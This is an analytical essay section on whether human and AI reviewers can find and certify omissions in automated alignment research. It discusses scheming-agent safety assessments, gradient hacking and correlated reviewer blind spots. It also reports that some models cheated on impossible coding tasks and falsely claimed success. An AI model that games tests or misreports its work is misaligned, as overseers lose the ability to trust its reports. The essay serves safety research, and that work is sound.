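An advocate of AI-only review could reply that choosing problems is just another search, in which some AI systems propose thousands of questions and others pick out the good ones. Wen and colleagues make a similar point about research taste, the ability to judge what is worth pursuing before seeing the results. They write that if all that counts is how the chosen directions turn out, it is debatable whether researchers need taste or "just diversity". Parts of the selection step already exist. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes an agent that writes a batch of candidate solutions, uses a trained model to pick the most promising one, and runs only that one. However, its selector can use the scores of earlier attempts,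 and no such scores exist for a list of possible omissions.

Better evidence comes from a study in which agents chose their own questions. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six frontier models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose small experiments inspired by each. A separate AI agent then attempted all 415 proposals. AI judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new, at roughly $8 each. An advocate could fairly say that this is a lot of worthwhile research for the money.

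Most of it was predictable, though. Of all the proposals, 44% matched an experiment on a list of obvious follow-ups, and only about 5% opened a new direction. On one paper, all eight runs of the four larger models began with the same check. The agents were also poor at ranking their own proposals. Kanke found no evidence that an agent's top-ranked proposal was better than the experiment it had written down first. When other AI models ranked the proposals, their top picks were original extensions of the paper less often than random picks would have been. This is a serious problem for AI-only review, because a filter with this tendency would throw out the unfamiliar questions the review is meant to find. A gatekeeper that screens for novelty would counteract the tendency but could not identify which novel questions to keep.

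Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide more useful evidence for this case in *IdeaTaste*. They had AI agents write more than 90,000 proposals from literature published up to 2025, then measured how well these matched papers that human researchers published in 2026. They set the human level by measuring how much each human paper overlapped with the others. On ideas, the agents reached only 18% of that level, but they fell short mainly on concrete approaches and research plans. They did much better at finding the problems that researchers went on to study. A review team needs problems more than plans, so this weakness may matter less for an agenda review than the 18% figure suggests.

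Matching a human paper is still a strange measure of success for someone looking for omissions, because an important question that the whole field has neglected would count as a miss. Zhong and colleagues partly addressed this by having experts rate proposals without knowing who had written them. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. Populations of agents up to 17 times larger didn't close the gap with human researchers either, which is evidence against the view that diversity can substitute for taste. None of the four fields in the study was alignment, and experts may undervalue unfamiliar ideas. But omissions are more likely to lie outside the published record, where the AI proposals did worst.

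The advocate can still object that disagreeing with people is not an error. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), eight models chose between a future direction that a paper's authors had recommended and a plausible alternative, and they often preferred the alternative consistently. A reviewer who shared all the authors' preferences would be of little use. However, the result does not show that the alternatives were better.

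AI companies don't seem to have settled the matter in practice. Kanke cites a METR assessment from early 2026 that found no evidence that any of four leading companies relied on agents to set research agendas. His study can't show that people would choose better, because it had no human participants. He suggests giving agents and human researchers the same fixed budget to spend on experiments of their choice, which would provide the comparison that both sides now lack.

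## The case that no review team can certify coverage

Finding omissions is useful, but a developer deciding whether to deploy a model also wants to know whether any serious ones remain. To answer that, a review team would have to certify coverage, which means saying with good reason that the programme has studied every question that matters. The best argument that no team can do this comes from Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. Only some of their argument applies here, because they don't discuss agenda reviews and most of their paper is about errors in research rather than gaps in it.

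### The argument, premise by premise

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a programme in which Agent *N* helps people study its successor, Agent *N*+1. The study ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent *N*+1 is not scheming. If the estimated probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent *N*+1, which then helps to assess Agent *N*+2. For this to work, the first agent must not be scheming, and each estimate must be calibrated, so that about 99% of the agents given a 99% chance of being safe really are safe. Bowkis and colleagues worry that people will fail to align the next agent but think they have succeeded. They set aside sabotage, and they also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next agent, because people would at least know that they had failed.

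The argument starts from the premise that nobody can measure the alignment of a very capable agent directly, because that would mean giving it the chance to do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately trained to have a fault, and probes that read a model's internal state. Someone must then judge what the results imply about the real agent.

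The next premise is that this judgement is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgement on it is systematically flawed. Not all fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise. For example, few people could define exactly what makes something look like a bus, but almost anyone can check whether a photo contains one. Bowkis and colleagues class both judging proxies and combining correlated evidence as hard to supervise. The footnote on research breadth adds a third task, steering a body of research, which includes deciding which directions are worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough.

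That last decision is about coverage. If the footnote is right, certifying coverage would rely on a kind of judgement that people systematically get wrong, and an AI reviewer trained on human verdicts would learn the same mistakes. The paper offers no evidence about breadth in particular. Its general evidence comes from the history of science, such as the belief, widely accepted by 19th-century physicists, that light travelled through an invisible "aether".

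Physics recovered from that mistake because people kept testing and revising their ideas. The final premise is that alignment research can't rely on this process, because an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned agent before anyone finds the error.

The problem also affects work that looks routine. An agent that red-teams a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, and each choice leaves something out. A reviewer who checks only the programme's list of topics would miss these smaller omissions.

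### Ten papers with one assumption

In Bowkis and colleagues' example, the ten reassuring papers share a theory, the persona selection model, which tries to explain why AI assistants might behave like humans. The example includes no numbers, but invented ones show how much damage one untested theory can do.

Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent is scheming and a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. Each paper reports a test that a safe agent always passes. If the theory is right, a scheming agent passes each test half the time, independently of the others. If the theory is wrong, the tests measure the wrong thing and a scheming agent passes all of them.

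A reviewer who treats the papers as independent will apply that 10% doubt to each one separately. A scheming agent would then pass any one test with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55, and all ten with probability 0.55<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.0025. By Bayes' rule, the chance of scheming falls from 20% to 0.06%. But the theory is either right for all ten papers or wrong for all ten, so the correct calculation is

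$$P(\text{ten passes} \mid \text{scheming}) = 0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1 \approx 0.101$$

This puts the chance of scheming at about 2.5%, roughly 40 times higher, even though none of the papers misreports its results.

More papers of the same kind would barely help. Even a thousand would leave the risk at about 2.4%, because they would all fail if the theory were wrong. A study that reduced the doubt about the theory itself from 10% to 1% would lower the risk to about 0.3%. The omission is this study, which nobody has done.

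A shared assumption can also start out true and become false. Researchers studying a weak agent can reasonably exclude gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training, for example to protect its goals. But if a later agent learns to do this, every paper that relied on the exclusion fails at once. Bowkis and colleagues also expect the number of properties that need testing to grow as agents become more capable. A list of questions that was complete for one agent could therefore be incomplete for the next, so reviewers would have to renew any certificate of coverage for each new model.

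Some work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) proposes mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help with combining papers. Such a map would make known assumptions easier to track, but it can only include assumptions that someone has noticed.

### From errors to omissions

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to catch than errors in human research. Some of these reasons apply to omissions much better than others do.

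Training on human feedback rewards research that looks right to human judges, so the errors that survive will tend to be ones that people don't notice. The same should happen with gaps. If raters mark down papers that lack a control experiment, agents will learn to include one, but raters won't penalise a gap that none of them thinks of. The effect is probably weaker for whole agendas for now, because people still choose the topics in the main AAR experiments.

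Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't. The paper gives the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test to the model taking it. This reason doesn't transfer well, and may even favour human reviewers. An unfamiliar kind of error can be hard to recognise, but an outside list written by a person might well include a question that only an AI system would forget. The exception is a question that arises only because an AI system did the research. Someone used to reviewing human work might never ask whether the file names had spoiled the experiment.

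The problem of correlated errors is the one that applies most directly to review teams. Copies of a model share weights, training and data, so an AI reviewer may miss the same question that the AI researcher missed. Adding people should help, since their errors overlapped less with AI models' errors in the one comparison discussed so far. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that human reviewers also share biases, and that a whole field can share assumptions and methods. A mixed team whose members all learned alignment from the same papers could still share a large blind spot.

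More research can answer more questions, but it also contains more errors, and hurried reviewers catch fewer of them. Reviewers also have more to search before they can say that a question is missing from it.

The most damaging possibility is that alignment methods for superhuman AI will rest on arguments that people can't follow. Someone who can't follow an argument can't identify its assumptions or tell which tests of them have been omitted. This is a concern about future research, however. The agents in the Chen study described their methods in short papers, and many of the methods were variations on published techniques.

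Agents that design their own metrics could make all of this worse. Bowkis and colleagues note that a flaw in a metric spreads to all the research that optimises against it. If a metric leaves out a type of failure, the later research will miss it too.

The paper makes an argument and reports no experiments of its own. It cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These results are good evidence that agents misreport their work on hard tasks, but weak evidence that such errors escape detection, because testers caught every case counted in these figures.

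### Carlsmith's more hopeful view

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some areas, they check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, such as biology, they can test a hypothesis with experiments and sometimes with mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, they can't use experiments or mathematics when they need them, so they can only think and argue.

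Carlsmith classes much of alignment research as normal science. One example he gives is an experiment in which training models to write insecure code made them misaligned in other ways. Researchers can follow up such a result with more experiments, which run at computer speed, and they can examine a model's internals far more easily than a neuroscientist can examine a brain. People have a fairly good record of judging this kind of work, so he is reasonably optimistic about automating it.

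He then wants developers to use large amounts of this automated research to improve how they evaluate everything else. For example, they could hide recent string theory results from an AI system and see whether physicists who don't know the field can use it to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI help lets people find them. A similar experiment could test agenda reviews by removing all the papers on a known problem and seeing whether the team notices.

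Carlsmith is still not optimistic about coverage itself. He counts identifying threats, setting overall strategies and choosing between empirical projects as conceptual work, where he thinks the human record is much weaker. He also says that any safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence. He therefore agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about much of the difficulty, but they disagree about how far checkable research will help people judge research they can't check.

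Bowkis and colleagues are sceptical because training on an easier task works only as well as the evaluations it relies on. If honesty tests don't measure honesty, an agent could learn to predict their results without learning anything about honesty. The experiment with removed papers has the same weakness, since a team could become very good at noticing missing topics that the field already knows about and still miss those it doesn't.

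### When the answer is "nothing is missing"

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* raised a sharper objection. The commenter had found two published figures for how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, roughly 1 millisecond and 10 milliseconds, and blamed the conflict on an unstated assumption behind one of them. Repeating the experiments would produce the same two numbers, so resolving the conflict required someone to think of the assumption.

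Carlsmith, who has since moved to Anthropic, agreed that science needs this kind of thinking, but replied that if an AI system suggested the explanation, people could probably test it. The commenter then asked what happens when the system doesn't suggest anything. A reviewer who asks whether a paper is missing an important idea can usually check an idea the system names, but can't check an answer that nothing is missing.

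Carlsmith answered that, as long as the system isn't deliberately withholding ideas, this is much like asking it for a better model architecture and testing its suggestions. That is a good reply about finding omissions, but it doesn't help with certifying coverage. A developer can use a better architecture without knowing whether an even better one exists, but a safety assessment depends on what the reviewers failed to find.

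Knowing when to stop looking is also hard. Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum about philosophical problems, Wei Dai points out that the tree of arguments and counterarguments grows exponentially and that nobody knows how much of it needs exploring. With five objections to every claim, six rounds would produce 15,625 branches. AI systems can write out more branches than people, but Dai worries that they may have poor judgement about which ones to pursue.

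### Feedback from the world

Research on AI capabilities has gaps too, but real-world results tend to expose them. Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute draws this contrast in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026). Researchers often have to choose between direct feedback and safe feedback. Testing a new drug on a patient is direct but may kill the patient, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a person.

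Capability research can get feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. A developer can train a system to make money in a simulated trading account, and later in a real one. Benchmarks or profits eventually settle even vague questions, such as whether a research idea is good. Griffin thinks that alignment may have no such feedback, because nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct it.

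A commenter in the LessWrong discussion similarly argued that revenue can ultimately ground judgements about capabilities, while alignment depends on potentially faulty human judgement. Carlsmith basically agreed and thought it very possible that capability research is inherently easier to automate. Bowkis and colleagues credit Griffin with a substantial contribution to their paper, so his note is not independent support for it.

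The contrast matters even more for omissions. A company may soon see a competitor profit from a capability improvement it overlooked, but it may not find out that it overlooked a safety question until a model fails. Current models do give some warning, as the findings of OpenAI's auditor agents show. This is reassuring only as far as lessons from current models apply to much stronger ones, which Griffin treats as an open question.

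### Finding omissions without certifying coverage

A hybrid team can be useful even if it can't certify anything. When it names a missing study, others can check the claim and do the study. In the ten-paper example, that one study cut the risk to about a ninth, and would have done so however many other omissions the team had missed.

The difficulty comes when a team finds nothing. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an agenda contains a serious omission, and that the team would find one with probability *c* if it were there. These numbers are invented too. After a clean report, the chance that the agenda still contains one is

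$$\frac{0.8(1-c)}{0.8(1-c) + 0.2}$$

If the team would catch a serious omission half the time, the chance is still 67%. If it would catch one nine times in ten, the chance is 29%. To get below 5%, the team would need to catch almost 99% of serious omissions.

Nobody knows what *c* is for a real team. Organisers could estimate it by planting omissions, but they can only plant ones they have thought of, and the team may be much worse at finding the rest. They could also estimate the number of unseen questions from the overlap between reviewers' lists. But the simplest version of this method assumes that reviewers miss things independently, and shared training and literature undermine that assumption.

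An overall safety assessment is a probability, so developers can make one without being certain that the review covered everything. They do need to make some allowance for questions that nobody asked, and a clean review gives them little reason to make that allowance small.

### What Bowkis and colleagues propose

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to improve human review, including better training for reviewers and requiring agents to point out the important decisions in their work. They also mention structured deliberation, such as the Delphi method, in which experts give their views separately and then revise them over several rounds after seeing a summary of the group's answers. The Delphi method would suit an agenda review because the experts start independently. However, Bowkis and colleagues think such measures are likely to be insufficient. Deliberation also can't help much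 with a question that none of the experts raises.

They also want experiments on how to structure human-AI teams. Non-experts would work with AI agents on research problems that people solved only after the agents' training data ended. The experimenters would vary each team's structure and review process, then measure how well each arrangement reproduces the correct results. To study omissions, the experimenters could instead give teams an old research agenda, ask which questions it should have included, and compare the answers with what later researchers found important. This comparison would give no credit for important questions the field still hasn't noticed.

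Another proposal would give people much less research to read and leave a safety assessment with fewer correlated results to combine. An agent would periodically produce a small number of entirely new studies that capture the findings of a large body of work. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "compactification". A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and developers could train the first agent to produce studies that make those predictions more accurate. It would be simpler to have an agent select the most important existing papers, but then people would have to trust its selection.

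Condensing the research wouldn't fill its gaps, even if the second agent predicted every conclusion correctly, because a question that nobody studied has no conclusion to predict. Condensing might also hide some gaps, because a sentence saying that a paper excluded gradient hacking may do little to improve the predictions and so could be left out. But people can read ten papers closely enough to ask what all ten assume, which they can't do with ten thousand. Developers could make this easier by requiring the new studies to list the original studies' assumptions and exclusions as well as their findings.

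## Do humans and AI systems miss different things?

A second reviewer improves coverage only by finding omissions that the first one missed. If two reviewers each miss half of the omissions, together they could find all of them or only half. Whether people belong in an agenda review therefore depends on how many omissions they find and how many of those AI systems miss.

### What overlap does to a second list

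Suppose one reviewer misses a fraction *a* of an agenda's omissions and another misses a fraction *b*. If *r* is the correlation between their misses, the fraction that both miss is

$$ab + r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second grows as the reviewers' errors become more correlated.

Suppose an agenda has 50 omissions. Human experts find 20 of them, so their miss rate *a* is 0.6, and an AI system finds 30, so its miss rate *b* is 0.4. If their errors are independent, both miss 24% of the omissions, or 12. The experts therefore find 8 of the 20 that the AI system missed. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 36%, or 18, and the experts add only 2. At a correlation of about 0.67, the experts would add nothing, because the AI system would already have found everything they did.

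The experts find 20 omissions in each of these cases, so testing them alone would show no difference between the cases. Separate scores for people and AI systems therefore can't show whether a mixed team is worthwhile.

Reviewers can make correlated errors even without shared training, because any two competent reviewers will tend to find the obvious omissions and miss the obscure ones. It is probably too optimistic to assume that the errors of almost any pair are completely independent.

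### Estimating what nobody found

In a real review, nobody knows that there are 50 omissions. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch some more. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population. This is the capture-recapture method, and for two lists of omissions it gives

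$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{\text{first list} \times \text{second list}}{\text{overlap}}$$

Software engineers have used the method to decide whether to keep inspecting a document for defects. *Context Engineering* (2026), a paper for practitioners, credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) explains that many defects each found by only one inspector suggest that many more remain, while inspectors who keep finding the same defects have probably found most of them.

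If their errors are independent, the experts and the AI system in the example both find 12 of the same omissions, and the estimate is 20 × 30 / 12 = 50, which is correct. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they both find 18 of the same omissions, and the estimate falls to about 33. The team has found 32 different omissions in total, so these shared blind spots would lead it to conclude that about one remained, when there are 18.

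| Correlation of misses | Omissions the experts add | Still hidden | Estimated total | Estimated still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 14 | 6 | 100 | 56 |
| 0 | 8 | 12 | 50 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 16 | 38 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18 | 33 | 1 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 0 |

The estimate can also be too high. If the experts concentrate on one part of the agenda and the AI system on another, their lists will have little in common even if few omissions remain. If the lists have nothing in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. A team using this method should therefore have both the experts and the AI system search the whole agenda.

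Adding reviewers improves the estimate of remaining omissions up to a point. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate. But even with four lists, the overlaps can't account for a question that none of the reviewers could have thought of. If all the reviewers looked for the same kinds of problems, it is sensible to treat the estimate as a minimum. A team should then take an estimate of 20 remaining omissions seriously but find little reassurance in an estimate of one.

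### What the meta-analyses measure

The largest body of evidence on human-AI teams comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026). In *AutoAnalysis*, they combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, as of October 2026. They express each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' average scores. Teams did clearly better than unaided people (*g* = 0.53), a result called augmentation. Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came with a score for the AI system alone. In those, teams did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI system (*g* = −0.35), so there was no overall synergy.

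The same researchers had found this pattern in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), with a synergy figure of −0.23 from 370 effect sizes, mostly for older kinds of AI. The two papers have few studies in common, which makes the pattern more convincing. Their confidence intervals overlap a great deal, and leaving out eight outlying experiments changes the newer figure to −0.20, so the results don't show that teams have got worse.

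AI agents did most of the work on the 2026 update, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each main step and had a model from a different developer check samples of its own. They acknowledge that models from different families may still make similar errors.

Teams showed more augmentation and synergy in the 2026 data when people and AI systems divided the work, for example by taking separate sub-tasks. This offers some support for having people and AI systems do different steps of a review, but the analysis was exploratory and didn't correct for the number of comparisons. In the 2024 data, only three experiments had assigned separate sub-tasks in advance, too few to show a clear effect.

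Neither average shows whether people help with a search. About 85% of the effect sizes in the 2024 analysis came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and in more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's input. In one such experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was right 73% of the time and people were right 55% of the time. Together they were right 69% of the time, presumably because people sometimes overruled the AI system when it was right. A team can try to avoid this by following whichever side is more confident, but it still has to pick one answer.

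Two lists of omissions don't conflict in this way, so a team can merge them. The team's coverage is then at least as high as its better member's, and higher unless one list contains every real omission on the other. In the example, the AI system alone found 30 real omissions, and the merged list contains between 30 and 38 when the correlation is zero or higher.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because any second list, including one from another AI system, has the same property. Merging also combines both sides' false alarms. A better test is whether the human list adds more than the team could have gained by spending the same money elsewhere. The obvious alternative is more AI reviewers, which would add less if AI systems' errors were similar.

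### How similar AI systems' errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for developer.

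Using different developers' models doesn't guarantee different errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the models. A review team would have gained almost no variety by pairing these two.

These figures don't translate directly into a correlation for the example. Kim and colleagues measured whether two models make the same mistake once both are wrong, whereas a team looking for omissions needs to know how often both are wrong in the first place. An older measure called error consistency comes closer. If *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share that chance would produce given their accuracy, then

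$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The correction for chance matters because two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions. When two reviewers have the same miss rate, *k* equals *r*.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. For the same reason, an AI system reviewing an agenda might be too quick to mark a question "covered" when a similar model had done the research.

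Newer evidence supports this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A vote discards an answer that only one model found, while a merged list of all the models' answers keeps it, so correlated models may be more useful for searching than for voting. The 98.4% probably overstates how much they would find in a review, because some of 15 models choosing from a few options will be right by luck, and a reviewer looking for omissions has no short list to guess from.

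There is less evidence on open-ended work. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that on creative tasks, different models' responses resembled each other much more than different people's did. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared a panel of human experts with a panel simulated by a language model. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but varied less between experts. That may be fine for estimating risk, but a search for omissions may depend on an unusual opinion, which the simulated panel would be less likely to include.

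None of this shows that a person is a better second reviewer than another AI system. The study by Shi and colleagues provides a rough guide, with correlations of 0.41 for human-model pairs and 0.60 for two leading models. With a correlation of 0.41, the experts in the example would add about 3 omissions to the AI system's 30. A second AI system that also finds 30, with a correlation of 0.60, would add about 5. Its misses are more closely correlated with the first system's, but it adds more than the experts because it finds more overall. To add as many while finding only 20, the experts would need a correlation below about 0.27.

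Different numbers could easily reverse this comparison. If the correlation between AI systems' errors rose to 0.8, the second system would find only about 2 more omissions. Experts who found 30 omissions instead of 20 would add about 7, with the correlation still at 0.41. A team can't tell which case applies without measuring both the miss rates and the overlap.

### Doctors and language models

Medical diagnosis offers the best measurements of how much people and AI systems overlap in a task that resembles a search. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from an online platform. Physicians and five language models diagnosed each case separately and could name any condition. The medical terminology used to match their answers lists more than 83,000 disorders.

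The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists of five in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician still named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, compared with about 51% of all cases. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.3 between physicians' errors and the models'. In the example of the 50 omissions, experts with that correlation would add about 4, half as many as they would if their errors were independent.

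Groups of five physicians found 55% to 65% of the diagnoses that a model had missed. This is much higher than the rate for one physician, but lower than the groups' 78% success rate across all cases. The diagnoses that all five physicians miss are probably hard, and models tend to miss them too.

Zöller and colleagues then merged the lists automatically, so nobody had to decide case by case whom to believe. The method gave more weight to diagnoses near the top of a list and to more accurate sources. Adding one physician improved the results of every model, even though most of the models were better than the average physician. Two models also agreed on the same wrong diagnosis more often than a physician and a model did. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians improved the group's results more than adding another physician did, so the study also supports mixed teams over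 all-human ones.

The models were Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and others of that generation, now well out of date. Better models would miss fewer diagnoses, and those they still missed might be harder for physicians too. The platform may have left out very rare and very ordinary cases. Every case also had an agreed answer, whereas an omission from a research agenda may have no recognised name for a reviewer to recall.

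A second set of medical studies shows how much the overlap between human and AI errors can vary. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) collected seven experiments in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. The published counts imply correlations between human and AI errors from 0.01 to 0.37. Five of the experiments used simulated AI systems, so their results partly reflect which mistakes the designers gave those systems. In the two with real systems, the correlation was 0.01 for a small study of spinal X-rays and 0.36 for a much larger one of colorectal lesions.

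These experiments also show that a team can fail to benefit from a low correlation between human and AI errors. Only three of the seven produced synergy. In the study of knee scans, the correlation was 0.04, and either the radiologist or the AI system was initially right in 95% of cases. The final decisions were right in 77%, compared with 80% for the AI system alone. A review team could likewise discard correct findings when it prunes its merged list.

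### Hazard analysis

Hazard analysis is more like agenda review than diagnosis is, because a diagnosis can be checked against a known correct answer. Engineers try to list every way a system could cause harm before anyone uses it, but they can't verify in advance that the list is complete. Some hazards are discovered only after an accident, and omissions from a research agenda can be just as hard to see beforehand.

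Researchers have been testing language models on hazard analysis since 2023, but mostly to see whether the output is any good. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) tested one on a simple water heater and found something useful in 64% of its responses. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to analyze an emergency braking system and a system for managing electricity demand. Its results tended to be less comprehensive, although they thought it might outperform human experts with careful design. Both studies are too old to be good evidence about current models. A count of useful responses also can't show whether engineers would have listed the same hazards without help.

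Direct comparisons of human and AI lists are rarer. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026), a study of security in mobile networks, used a language model to extract attacks and defences from published papers, then compared the results with a list made by people. The model found 125 items that weren't on the human list. The researchers sorted these by how well the papers supported them, and one category was for single items split into too many pieces, so not all 125 are real additions. The model was also reading papers that already described the attacks, while a reviewer looking for omissions has to notice what no paper describes.

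The example closest to alignment research doesn't compare what humans and AI systems miss. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), one instance of a language model proposed ways that using advanced AI inside a company could go wrong, and another grouped them into types. The paper cautions that such help can skew which scenarios people consider, and it presents its results as candidates instead of a complete list. It has no list that people wrote independently, so nobody can tell what the model left out.

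Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, offers a formula for merging independent hazard lists when reviewers share blind spots. With *n* people who each find a fraction *h* of the hazards, and an AI system that finds a fraction *m*, the expected share found is

$$1 - \rho s - (1-\rho)(1-h)^{n}(1-m)$$

Here ρ is the strength of the correlation and *s* is the probability of a shared blind spot. In Siddique's example, three people each find 85% of hazards, an AI system finds 65%, ρ = 0.3 and *s* = 0.4. Together they find 88%. Nearly all of the 12% they miss comes from shared blind spots, which adding more people would not reduce.

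Siddique chose these values for illustration, and they are slightly inconsistent. With one person instead of three, the formula gives 84%, slightly less than the 85% he assumes that person would find alone, but merging lists can't lower the share found. The formula is useful for its structure, in which extra reviewers quickly eliminate ordinary oversights. After that, a team can improve only by recruiting someone who doesn't share its blind spots, perhaps from outside alignment research.

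Evidence from medicine and from the study by Shi and colleagues suggests that people and AI systems miss different things, though less often than they would if their misses were independent. In the running example, correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 would roughly halve what human experts add to an AI system's list. The experts may still be worth including if one of the questions they add is serious. But no one has measured the correlation for omissions from a research agenda, and it could be quite different.

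### A trial with deleted topics

Organisers could test whether humans and AI systems miss different things by deleting some topics from the agenda of a completed research programme and asking teams to say what is missing. A team of human experts, a team of AI systems and a hybrid team would each review the same edited agenda.

The agenda would have to be newer than the models' training data, since otherwise a model's answers might draw on that data to name the deleted topics. The AI systems would need to work without internet access, and nobody who already knew the programme could take part. Fully deleting a topic would take a lot of work, because other papers might cite the missing work or mention it among their limitations. An assistant who hadn't seen the original could search the edited version for leftover clues.

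All three teams should have the same budget and the same limit on list length. Without that limit, an AI team could do well just by listing thousands of questions. With equal budgets, the organisers could tell whether the money for human experts would have been better spent on more AI reviewers. The hybrid team's human and AI members should again write separate lists, so that the organisers can see who found what. Judges who didn't know which team had written an entry would decide whether it matched a deleted topic.

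Because the organisers would know which topics they had deleted, they could calculate each side's miss rate and the correlation between the two sides' misses. They could also check the capture-recapture estimate against the true number of deleted topics. With 50 deleted topics, the correlation would have a standard error of about 0.14, which is small enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from zero, but not 0.4 from 0.3. Removing 50 topics from one agenda would leave very little of it, so it would be better to remove five from each of ten agendas.

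Organisers can delete only topics that someone has already thought of. They could still make the test harder by favouring topics that a programme took up only after an unexpected result, since its own staff had once overlooked them. If the experts recovered few of the topics that the AI systems missed, even on this harder test, a developer would have little reason to pay experts to write lists, though it might still want them to check and rank the AI systems' suggestions.

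## Do human reviewers defer too much to their AI partners?

In the earlier example, an AI system finds 30 of an agenda's 50 omissions, and human experts who search for themselves can add several more. If the experts instead just read and approve the AI system's list, only the AI system has reviewed the agenda, and the team misses the other 20 omissions without noticing.

This is overreliance, since the experts would have found some of those 20 omissions on their own. The opposite mistake is underreliance, in which people reject an AI system's judgement when it is right. For example, an expert might strike a sound question off the AI system's list because it looks odd. Telling a team to be more sceptical of AI suggestions may therefore cause it to miss some omissions while helping it catch others.

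### Missing what the machine misses

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output, which psychologists first described in aviation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, as summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributes the bias to how people allocate their attention. That would explain errors of omission well, because someone who focuses on what the system flags has less attention for everything else.

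Much of the medical evidence concerns errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. In 2012, Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of software that advises clinicians. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they proposed measuring automation bias by counting the cases in which wrong advice replaced a person's right answer. The same paper cites a later meta-analysis in which wrong advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. Goddard's measure can't detect problems that both the person and the software miss, because it only counts cases in which the software gave wrong advice.

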